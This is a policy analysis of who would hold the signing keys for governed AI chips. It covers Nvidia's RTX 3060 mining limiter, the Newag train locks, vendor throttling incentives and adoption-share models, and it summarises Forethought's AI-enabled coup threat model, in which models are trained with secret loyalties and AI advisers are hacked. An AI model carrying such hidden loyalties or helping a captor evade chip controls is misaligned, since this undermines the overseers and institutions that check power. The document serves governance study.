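A chip's manufacturer may well be the first organization with a working policy key, because it already signs the firmware and knows how to guard a signing key. Its interest in keeping customers, beating rivals and protecting investments could also influence how it uses that key. Nvidia openly slowed some of its graphics cards in 2021, and researchers in Poland accuse the train maker Newag of secretly disabling trains that a competitor had serviced.

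### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid users for running huge numbers of calculations. That February Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card with software that checked for signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's speed when it found them. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach gamers, according to Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down*. On the day it announced the mining limiter, Nvidia also announced a separate line of processors for miners, and the limiter made the gaming card a poor substitute for them.

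HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the BIOS (the code that starts the card) and the driver (the software that controls the card). The limiter lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia released a test driver for developers, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Notebookcheck reported that the card then mined at 45 to 50 million hashes a second, up from 25 million. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. The driver was a genuine Nvidia release, so users did not need to break the card's security to mine faster.

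Nvidia then changed the cards. Those shipped from mid-May needed driver 466.27 or later and would not run 470.05, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia numbered several series in parallel. A rollback check that only compared version numbers would have accepted the faulty 470.05 driver.

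PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported Nvidia's promise that existing cards would not be slowed. Buyers of the RTX 3060 could find out about the limit before they paid, and anyone with an early card and the faulty driver could keep both. Owners of governed chips might have neither protection, because a vendor with the policy key could slow a chip years after selling it, and the owner could not keep the old rules once they expired.

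### The Newag trains

Newag built the Impuls trains for Polish regional railways. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, overhauled several of them and then could not get them to start. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and worked out what it did.

In December 2023 the researchers reported code that disabled a train after it had stood for about ten days at GPS coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. Other code reacted when a mechanic replaced a part with one that had a different serial number. On some trains, pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab removed the lock. The coordinates are the most damaging evidence, because a real safety fault should not depend on who owns the workshop, but they do not show who wrote the code.

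Newag denied installing any locks and suggested that somebody else had tampered with the trains. In July 2024 it sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, 2024). It claimed €1.37 million in damage to its reputation (Railway Supply, *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*, 2024). The copyright case opened on 28 August. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, Newag conceded that the researchers had not modified the trains' software. This makes it much harder to argue that they planted the locks, though it does not prove that Newag did. *Hacked Polish Trains* (Railway News, March 2025) still described the code as alleged and the legal dispute as ongoing.

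If the allegations are true, Newag stood to gain, since a railway whose trains failed at SPS would have good reason to send the next ones to Newag. SPS could investigate because its researchers could copy the software out of the trains. FlexHEG's secure enclosure is meant to stop an owner from doing this to a guarantee processor. Unless the vendor had to publish its firmware, the enclosure that protects the rules from a dishonest owner would also keep owners from investigating a dishonest vendor.

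### Nvidia's position in 2026

Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips. Its exact share depends on whether one counts the chips that companies such as Google design and use in their own data centres. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross profit of $72.1 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar after paying the direct costs of its products. It also reported that data centres brought in $89.0 billion of the revenue, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

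Nvidia puts much of its profit into companies that buy or use its chips. In the first half of its financial year, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, as it announced with its results for the previous year. TechSpot lists stakes worth $4.7 billion in CoreWeave and $329 million in Nebius, two companies that rent out AI computing. Nvidia has also offered up to $105 billion of credit support, a promise to back other companies' obligations, for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. In September 2026, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion.

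The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. According to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the inquiry covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers. Officials have also asked whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. A related investigation concerns Groq, a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed and whose executives it hired. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

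The question closest to chip governance is whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Officials are exploring this, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. France's competition authority has a separate investigation. In July 2026, Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end* reported that the authority had not yet decided whether to issue formal objections.

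Nvidia denies that its investments buy better treatment. When it announced plans to invest in OpenAI in September 2025, it said that supply to other customers would not suffer and that every customer would remain a priority, with or without an equity stake. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), it has also promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and clouds, and that the platform's users will not need Nvidia's own systems. Outsiders can check the Hugging Face promises fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to check how Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers, since each buyer knows only its own order.

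### When throttling a customer would pay

Suppose a vendor owns part of one AI developer and can slow the chips of its competitor. Leaving aside the law, throttling pays if

**s × G > L**

where *s* is the fraction of the favoured developer that the vendor owns, *G* is the rise in that developer's value and *L* is the chip profit that the vendor loses.

If a chip vendor owned 10% of Alder in the earlier example, slowing Northfield's chips for four months would increase the value of the vendor's stake by $2 billion, because customers would move to Alder and raise its value by $20 billion. Northfield normally buys $4 billion of chips a year, which earns the vendor a gross profit of $3 billion at Nvidia's margin. If Northfield took all its business elsewhere for a year, the vendor would lose that $3 billion, more than its stake gained. If Northfield could replace only a third of its orders,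 the vendor would lose $1 billion in profit and come out $1 billion ahead overall.

The break-even stake is *L* divided by *G*, so the vendor would need more than 15% of Alder in the first case and more than 5% in the second. If Northfield boycotted the vendor for three years, the lost orders would cost the vendor $9 billion and raise the break-even stake. If the vendor also owned 10% of Northfield, and Northfield's value fell by $20 billion, the loss on that stake would cancel the gain on its stake in Alder. Nvidia's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give it less reason to favour either one than a stake in only one would.

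Throttling chips already in a customer's data centre is cheaper for the vendor than refusing to sell new ones, because the vendor has already been paid for the old chips and risks only future sales. Some sales might even increase for a while, because Northfield would need extra chips to make up for the slowdown and Alder would need more to serve its new customers. In a shortage, the vendor could sell Northfield's cancelled order to another buyer, which would bring *L* close to zero.

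But a vendor has a strong reputational reason not to do this, because every other customer would wonder whether its own chips were next. At Nvidia's recent rate of sales, losing 1% of a year's data-centre revenue would cost about $2.7 billion in gross profit, more than the $2 billion gain in the example. The biggest customers can also respond by designing their own chips, which Google already does with help from Broadcom.

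Nvidia's accounts suggest that it still has far more to gain from selling chips than from helping the companies it owns shares in. Its holdings in publicly traded companies were worth about $47.7 billion in July. If throttling raised the value of all of them by 10%, Nvidia would gain about $4.8 billion, roughly six days of its gross profit. Its private stakes would add to this and are growing quickly, but an open attack on a large customer would still be a bad bet for now.

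A hidden or deniable slowdown is more plausible, because it would hurt the vendor's reputation only if customers found out and believed it was deliberate. A vendor that wrote the technical part of a safety rule could choose a threshold that spared its favourite, as version 41 spared Alder. It could also approve one customer's new software a few weeks late. Vendors are already developing tools to track chips after sale, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, though monitoring a chip gives a vendor much less power than controlling it.

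### The White House and Nvidia

A vendor can also misuse its keys on a government's behalf. Apple contested an order to sign software in 2016, but a vendor on good terms with the administration might sign software without being ordered to.

Nvidia depends on the US government for permission to export. In April 2025 the government required it to get a licence before selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. That August, President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. AMD, a rival chip designer, accepted the same terms. Nvidia did not challenge the deal in court, although lawyers questioned it because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids charging for licences.

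The deal may have raised very little money. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation to put it into effect, and China discouraged its companies from buying the chips. A year later, Nvidia's forecast assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China. Still, one of the world's richest companies had accepted legally doubtful terms to get a licence. An official who wanted a vendor to sign a policy update could offer a similar bargain without issuing an order that a court could review.

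Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nobody has publicly proved those links, and Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump called for his return over the following days, and on 23 November the board unanimously reinstated him.

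Trump was clearly involved. A White House spokesman said the president was "totally involved", Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The board said it was confident, based on input from senior levels of the government, that Huang posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of planning by administration officials. The claim that Trump phoned into a board meeting is less certain, because it comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the news site Semafor.

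The directors also had an obvious commercial reason to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. There is no public evidence that Trump asked for anything in exchange, or that the two men discussed control over chips. Even so, Huang now owes his job partly to a president whose administration licenses his exports and is investigating his company. In Iran, the authorities replaced the head of Irancell during a shutdown. An American president cannot appoint Nvidia's chief executive, but Trump helped change the board's decision in less than a week.

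The company may also influence the government. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department halted an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping Nvidia chips reach China, after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The order of events does not establish why the department stopped. The Justice Department has continued its own inquiry into chip smuggling, and *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (ABC News, 2026) cites sources who said the department had subpoenaed Nvidia.

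A vendor and an administration that needed each other could harm a company in Northfield's position more than either could alone. The administration could provide the safety rationale and ignore complaints about competition, while the vendor provided the signature.

### Separating the firmware key from the policy key

One remedy would be to let the vendor keep the key that signs firmware and give the policy key, which signs the chip's rules, to another party. The vendor could then fix bugs but not write rules, and the other party could not change the firmware.

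This would achieve little by itself, because the firmware checks the policy signatures. The vendor could sign firmware that accepted a ruleset with no valid signature, or that reported version 40 while enforcing stricter rules. Engineers could put the checking code in read-only memory at the factory, where no update could change it, but then nobody could fix a flaw in that code without replacing the hardware.

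Alternatively, the guarantee processor could require an independent reviewer's signature on its firmware as well as the vendor's. Before signing, the reviewer would read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result was identical to the vendor's file. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw, this review would delay the fix and leave chips exposed for longer. The reviewer would therefore need engineers on call, and the vendor should not be able to skip the review by declaring an emergency.

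A second signature on the guarantee processor's firmware would leave the vendor's ordinary software unchecked. Nvidia's mining limiter worked partly through the driver, and a vendor could slow an AI chip through its driver or power settings without changing the ruleset. Owners can defend against this fairly well by running the same test before and after an update and keeping the old driver if the chip gets slower. Two German-language hardware sites used this kind of test to confirm that driver 470.05 had removed the mining limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The defence depends on the owner's right to refuse an update, so an operating licence should not force a data centre to install the vendor's latest driver.

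### Competition law and rival suppliers

Competition law could punish a vendor that throttled a customer to help a company it partly owned. Under US antitrust law, an injured company can sue for three times its losses, which would add a large expected penalty to *L*. But antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under Biden and was still open in late October 2026, while Northfield had four months. The department is also part of the executive branch, so it would be a weak check on a vendor that was helping the administration, though there is no sign that Trump has been directly involved in the current inquiry.

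A rule made in advance would work better than a lawsuit afterwards. Legislators could bar any company that holds a policy key from owning shares in AI developers or cloud firms. This would make *s* zero in the inequality, so the vendor would have nothing to gain through its investments. Nvidia would probably resist, because its investments help customers pay for data centres full of its chips. It could keep those investments by giving up the policy key, which would also be a good outcome.

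Rival suppliers would raise *L* by giving customers an alternative. AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with AI developers and cloud companies. But changing supplier takes time because many developers have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* covers a report in which France's competition authority raised concerns about CUDA. Northfield could not rewrite its systems and fill a data centre with new chips in a few weeks, so it would need a second supplier before any dispute began.

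It would also have to choose that supplier carefully. Google rents its AI chips to other developers, but it owns all of its AI business, so *s* is 1. In the earlier example, a vendor that owned all of Alder would gain $20 billion by throttling Northfield, far more than the $3 billion it would lose in a year. AMD has no comparable AI business, but in 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of its shares. A stake that large might give a developer some influence over a chip company.

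A second supplier would protect Northfield only against a vendor acting for itself. If the law required every AI chip to accept policies from the same signers, AMD's chips would enforce version 41 just as Nvidia's did.

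## How much power control of the chips would give

Slowing Northfield would damage one company. Captured chip rules would help somebody seize or keep control of a country only if they weakened many opponents at once, when it mattered. How far the rules could do this depends mainly on how many chips comply with them and what people could use instead of those chips.

### AI-enabled coups

In the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, examine how a small group might use very advanced AI to take over a country. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a takeover could happen even in an established democracy.

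"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. With *singular loyalty*, a leader replaces soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only the leader. With *secret loyalty*, an insider such as a company's chief executive trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which passes it on to the models it helps to build, until some of them are running military equipment. With *exclusive access*, a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else and use it to develop weapons, break into military systems or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

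Control of AI chips would mainly help a leader keep powerful AI from others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discusses executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power. He says such a leader would gain a big strategic advantage by controlling powerful AI, if they could also "deny access to similarly powerful AI to their opponents". A policy key would help the leader deny that access, but it would not improve their own AI.

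Control of the chips has a smaller effect on the two kinds of loyalty, and it could increase or reduce the danger. A captor could use a rule that chips run only signed models to exclude any model that refused illegal orders. If the people in control were honest, the same hardware could make secret loyalties harder to insert. Forethought recommends storing a fingerprint of each model right after training so that people can later check whether it has been altered, and a guarantee processor could run that check every time the model loads.

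Forethought's proposed safeguards include rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Developers would enforce these rules with audits, logs of how staff use the models, and security that holds even against senior executives. To spread power more widely, governments and companies would tell legislators and outside experts what the newest models can do, give several institutions access to those models, and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

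Captured chip rules could undo much of that last safeguard. A legislature with access to a leading model would get little use from it if the chips ran at a fifth of their normal speed. If the rules covered military chips, an army with three AI suppliers would have only one left after a captor stopped the chips the other two depended on.

Forethought acknowledges several of the limits of its argument. The dangers depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and the loyalty scenarios also require armies or governments that have handed much of their work to AI. A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards. Sharing hacking or military capabilities more widely makes a coup harder, but it also gives terrorists and foreign spies more places to steal them from. Instructing a model to follow the law does not settle what it should do when a president and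 a court disagree about what the law is.

Forethought also expected fewer companies to remain at the frontier as costs rose. By the end of 2025 this had not happened, at least in computing power, where five developers were within a factor of three of each other.

### Who has the computing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures computing in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI.

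Those five developers probably used less than half of the AI computing then in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of them were running. Much of the computing the five developers didn't use went to recommending posts and advertisements, running smaller models or doing scientific work. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If two companies started with 20% of the world's AI computing and their computing grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. A captor who wanted to weaken most of the country's advanced AI would then have very few targets.

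Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

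An American administration could reach most of the country's AI computing by contacting five companies, even without governed chips. Chip rules would help it mainly if those companies refused to cooperate, or if it wanted to single out a developer that had a site to itself. For example, Amazon's campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-fifths of the computing power Anthropic was using.

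### How quickly governed chips would dominate

Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip sold is a governed chip. The older chips stay ungoverned, but they make up a shrinking part of the total. If the total capacity sold doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/9) in *t* months. The old chips are then 2^(−t/9) of the total, and the governed share is

**1 − 2^(−t/9)**

The nine-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI, which found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which also means it doubled about every nine months.

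Growth might slow, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and three more years of doubling every nine months would multiply the world's capacity by 16. The law might also cover only some chips. The table shows the governed share if capacity doubles every 18 months instead, and if only half of the new capacity is governed.

| Months after the start | All new chips governed, 9-month doubling | All governed, 18-month doubling | Half governed, 9-month doubling | Half governed, 18-month doubling |
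|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 29% | 25% | 15% |
| 18 | 75% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 36 | 94% | 75% | 47% | 38% |

With full coverage, slower industry growth only delays the takeover. Exemptions would protect opponents better, because with half coverage the governed share never passes 50%, however long the captor waits.

The calculation assumes that a country's computing grows at the world's rate and that its old chips never wear out. Retiring old chips would raise the governed share. New chips take roughly three to six months to go from sale to operation, and buyers who saw the law coming would stock up on ungoverned ones, both of which would lower the share. Each month of installation time or of purchases brought forward delays the whole curve by a month, so three months of each would move the halfway point from month 9 to month 15.

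The starting day could be years away, because manufacturers would first have to redesign the leading chips. Petrie and Aarne allowed a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier, by which time the governed share in the formula would be between 92% and 97%. Manufacturers keep selling old designs after new ones appear, so the law would also have to stop those sales. Firmware that put existing chips under the rules would shorten the wait.

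### What a throttled developer keeps

If a share *g* of a company's computing is governed and the captor cuts it to a fraction *r* of normal speed, the ungoverned part still runs at full speed. The company keeps (1 − g) + gr, or

**1 − g(1 − r)**

Northfield's governed chips ran at a fifth of their normal speed, so *r* is 0.2. If half of Northfield's computing were governed, it would keep 60% of its capacity. The next table assumes that all new chips are governed, that capacity doubles every nine months and that Northfield's mix of old and new chips matches the country's.

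| Months after the start | Governed share | Kept if governed chips run at a fifth | Kept if governed chips stop | Setback from running at a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 60% | 50% | about 4 months |
| 18 | 75% | 40% | 25% | about 7 months |
| 36 | 94% | 25% | 6% | about 10 months |

The last column converts lost computing into lost time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company left with a fifth of its computing could therefore train models about as large as those the leaders trained a year earlier. This is only a rough guide, because good researchers can make up for some missing computing and developers have disclosed little about their recent training runs.

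Companies that grow faster than average would lose more, since a larger share of their chips would be new. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, 65% of a company's chips would be governed after nine months and 88% after 18. Clusters that mix governed and ungoverned chips could also perform worse than the formula suggests. When many chips train one model together, the fast ones often have to wait for the slow ones, so the whole cluster might run at the governed chips' speed until engineers separated the two kinds.

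Slowing several companies at once would create something closer to exclusive access. Suppose a captor favoured a developer with as much computing as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and cut four rivals the size of the other companies to a quarter of their capacity. Without the captor buying any chips, the favourite's share of the five companies' computing would rise from 28% to 61%. It would go from having about 10% more computing than its nearest rival to having more than four times as much.

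### Ways around the rules

Old chips would remain useful. If every chip sold after 2025 had been governed, the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold would still have been enough to give more than eleven companies as much computing as OpenAI had at the time. But if the world's total doubled every nine months, it would reach 320 million after three years. A developer that wanted a tenth of that would need 32 million, more than it could get by renting every old chip.

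Consumer graphics cards would help people who need less computing. According to Epoch AI, one top gaming card can run models that match the best models of six to twelve months earlier, though the real gap may be wider because developers often tune small models for the standard tests. People also need someone to publish those models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026. A newspaper could therefore run a good AI assistant on its own machines, but a large developer could not replace a data centre with gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie doubt that there are enough cards for anyone to stockpile on that scale, and point out that a bigger stockpile would be easier to notice.

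Foreign clouds would protect developers more in some countries than in others. Companies outside China own about 95% of the world's AI computing, so a Chinese developer has plenty of foreign suppliers, if its government lets it pay them and send them data. For an American developer, the foreign data centre would often belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, which an American administration could pressure at home.

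If the law or the captor reached only one manufacturer, a company that designs its own chips could escape much of the control. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing. But Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly 4 million of it in its own chips, called TPUs. If someone slowed every Nvidia chip Google owned to a fifth of its speed, Google would keep about 84% of its computing. Anthropic would also have alternatives to Nvidia, because it rents Google's and Amazon's chips. The supply of TPUs is growing quickly, too. Broadcom, which helps to make them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

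Aarne and Petrie note that someone could run a forbidden model by tampering with a few chips, but would need to tamper with many to develop a new one in secret. They also worry that somebody might find a single flaw that unlocks a huge number of chips at once. A company in Northfield's position could use such a flaw to escape the slowdown, but it would have to keep thousands of unlocked chips running in a building that police could search. Whoever had captured the governance system would find the flaw more useful, because they could quietly unlock a favoured company's chips and leave everyone else's locked.

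If a company lost much of its computing, better algorithms would restore its services sooner than its position among competitors. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a company cut to a fifth of its computing could offer its old service again within about nine months, or somewhat longer if part of the saving came from new chips that it could not use. But its competitors would have the same algorithms and five times the computing. Aarne and Petrie make the general point that better methods help everyone, so whoever has more computing tends to stay ahead.

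### A lasting lead and a decisive week

Someone who captured this control could use it to build an advantage over years. A company that is ten months behind loses customers, and with them the money for its next data centre. Forethought expects delays to matter much more once AI does most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in capability. If the favoured developer reached that point while its rivals were throttled, they might not catch up even after the restrictions ended.

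Lasting control also gives opponents time to respond. Companies can sue, move work abroad and buy exempt hardware, and voters can remove the government. Holding back most of a country's developers would also help foreign competitors. That would worry the army and security services, whose support a captor would probably need.

A short advantage could instead help plotters convince others that they have already won. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups, which argues that plotters mainly need to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. That is why they seize radio stations and announce victory. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that two-thirds of an army ought to beat the other third. Davidson replied that the majority would win if its members knew they were on the same side, but that people who hear no opposition may each decide it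 is safer to go along.

A captor could therefore gain a lot by weakening opponents for a few days after a disputed election. With governed chips, it could slow the AI services that journalists use to check videos, lawyers use to prepare emergency challenges and legislators use to study a sudden decree. A short slowdown would be enough, because an American president takes office about eleven weeks after the election, and Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction against the Pentagon's blacklisting even though the court moved quickly.

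Switching to ungoverned chips or foreign providers would also help less in a crisis. A developer with plenty of ungoverned chips might need days to move its service onto them, and a foreign contract could take weeks to arrange. Whoever captured the governance system would not need governed chips to be a large share of all chips if the one service everybody relied on ran on new, governed ones.

For now, though, chip control would be a poor way to silence opponents during such a week, because lawyers and journalists can still work without AI, and a phone and internet shutdown would silence them faster. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules on AI for a few hours. An attack on domestic opponents could succeed with a smaller advantage, because it would only have to keep them from acting. But it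 would show every chip owner what the keys could be used to do, so whoever held them might get only one chance.

The danger would grow if institutions came to depend on AI. Forethought imagines plotters hacking the AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support. Someone who had captured the policy keys could also shut off the AI advisers of any unit that hesitated. Officers who were no longer used to planning without AI would find it harder to organize resistance.

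### What else a captor would need

A group that captured chip governance would also need capable AI of its own, since slowing everyone else would help it little if it had nothing better. In practice, it would need either a government laboratory with models comparable to those of leading developers, or the cooperation of at least one such developer, whose engineers might object or leak. It would also have to keep its own side's chips running, often in the same clouds that its opponents used. That would require accurate records of who was using which chips, and exemptions that worked the first time.

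The captor would also have to hold the keys throughout the crisis. If a signer defected, the captor's opponents might be able to restore the old rules or stop its chips.

Being able to slow down data centres does not give anyone the power to make arrests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but those soldiers still had to take part, and until robots replace soldiers, somebody has to persuade them. A head of state already commands the police and the army, at least on paper, and may only need courts and legislators to hesitate. A chip manufacturer that captured the keys would have no such forces. It could ruin a competitor, but it would need a partner with soldiers to take over a country.

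## Independent agencies after the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026

A president who could dismiss every signer could easily keep control of the policy keys through a crisis. For most of the past century, Congress could have guarded against this by giving the keys to an independent agency. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* describes this as an agency whose leaders the president cannot legally remove for political reasons. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not protect the leaders of most such agencies from such removal, but made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

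### How Congress insulated agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was the model for independent agencies. A 1914 law gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

If a body like this held policy keys, capturing it would take time. If every commissioner served a full term, a president would fill about three of the five seats in four years, and so would not have appointed a majority until late in the term. The party limit would leave at least two seats for people outside the president's party, who could object in public. But the fixed terms and the party limit both depend on the dismissal rule, because a president who can fire commissioners at will does not have to wait for their terms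 to end.

Franklin Roosevelt tested that rule in 1933 by firing William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his estate sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the estate. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that a president could fire a postmaster at will. The Court now said the FTC was different because the agency worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and held no executive power. Congress later created many more agencies of this kind, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is probably the closest American model for a body that would govern AI chips.

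### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Supreme Court reversed them 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

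Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates to help carry out the laws, and can answer for their work only if free to dismiss them. He found support in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in *Myers*. He thought the 1935 Court had taken an "almost fictional" view of the FTC, which now enforces about 80 statutes. The agency writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, and Roberts classed all of this as executive. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

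The majority left some questions open. A body that only investigates and informs may hold no executive power. Congress may still be able to protect the judges of specialist courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress had placed some bodies beyond full presidential control since the founding. The chief justice and the vice president, for example, both sat on a commission that managed the early national debt. Roberts replied that the president could have removed them from the commission, though not from their main jobs. Sotomayor also said that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies, whose design kept them from being used against political enemies or to do favours for allies. The FTC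 was down to two commissioners, which showed how little the other protections achieved without the dismissal rule.

In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to other commissions that issue binding regulations, decide claims or bring cases in federal court. A chip commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would at least issue binding regulations.

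### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook's term on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors runs until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her on social media of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Trump posted within half an hour that she must resign, and five days later he tried to fire her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

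In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts, again writing for the majority, noted that governors serve 14-year terms and that a president can legally remove them only "for cause". This protection entitles them to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond by a set deadline. A social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet that standard. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it required something substantial, since otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal.

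Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC mainly by its history. Private shareholders chose most of the directors of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political control would damage public trust in a national bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court held the governors' protection constitutional, although the case had reached it only as a request for interim relief. Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Other dissenters thought the majority had decided too much at such an early stage.

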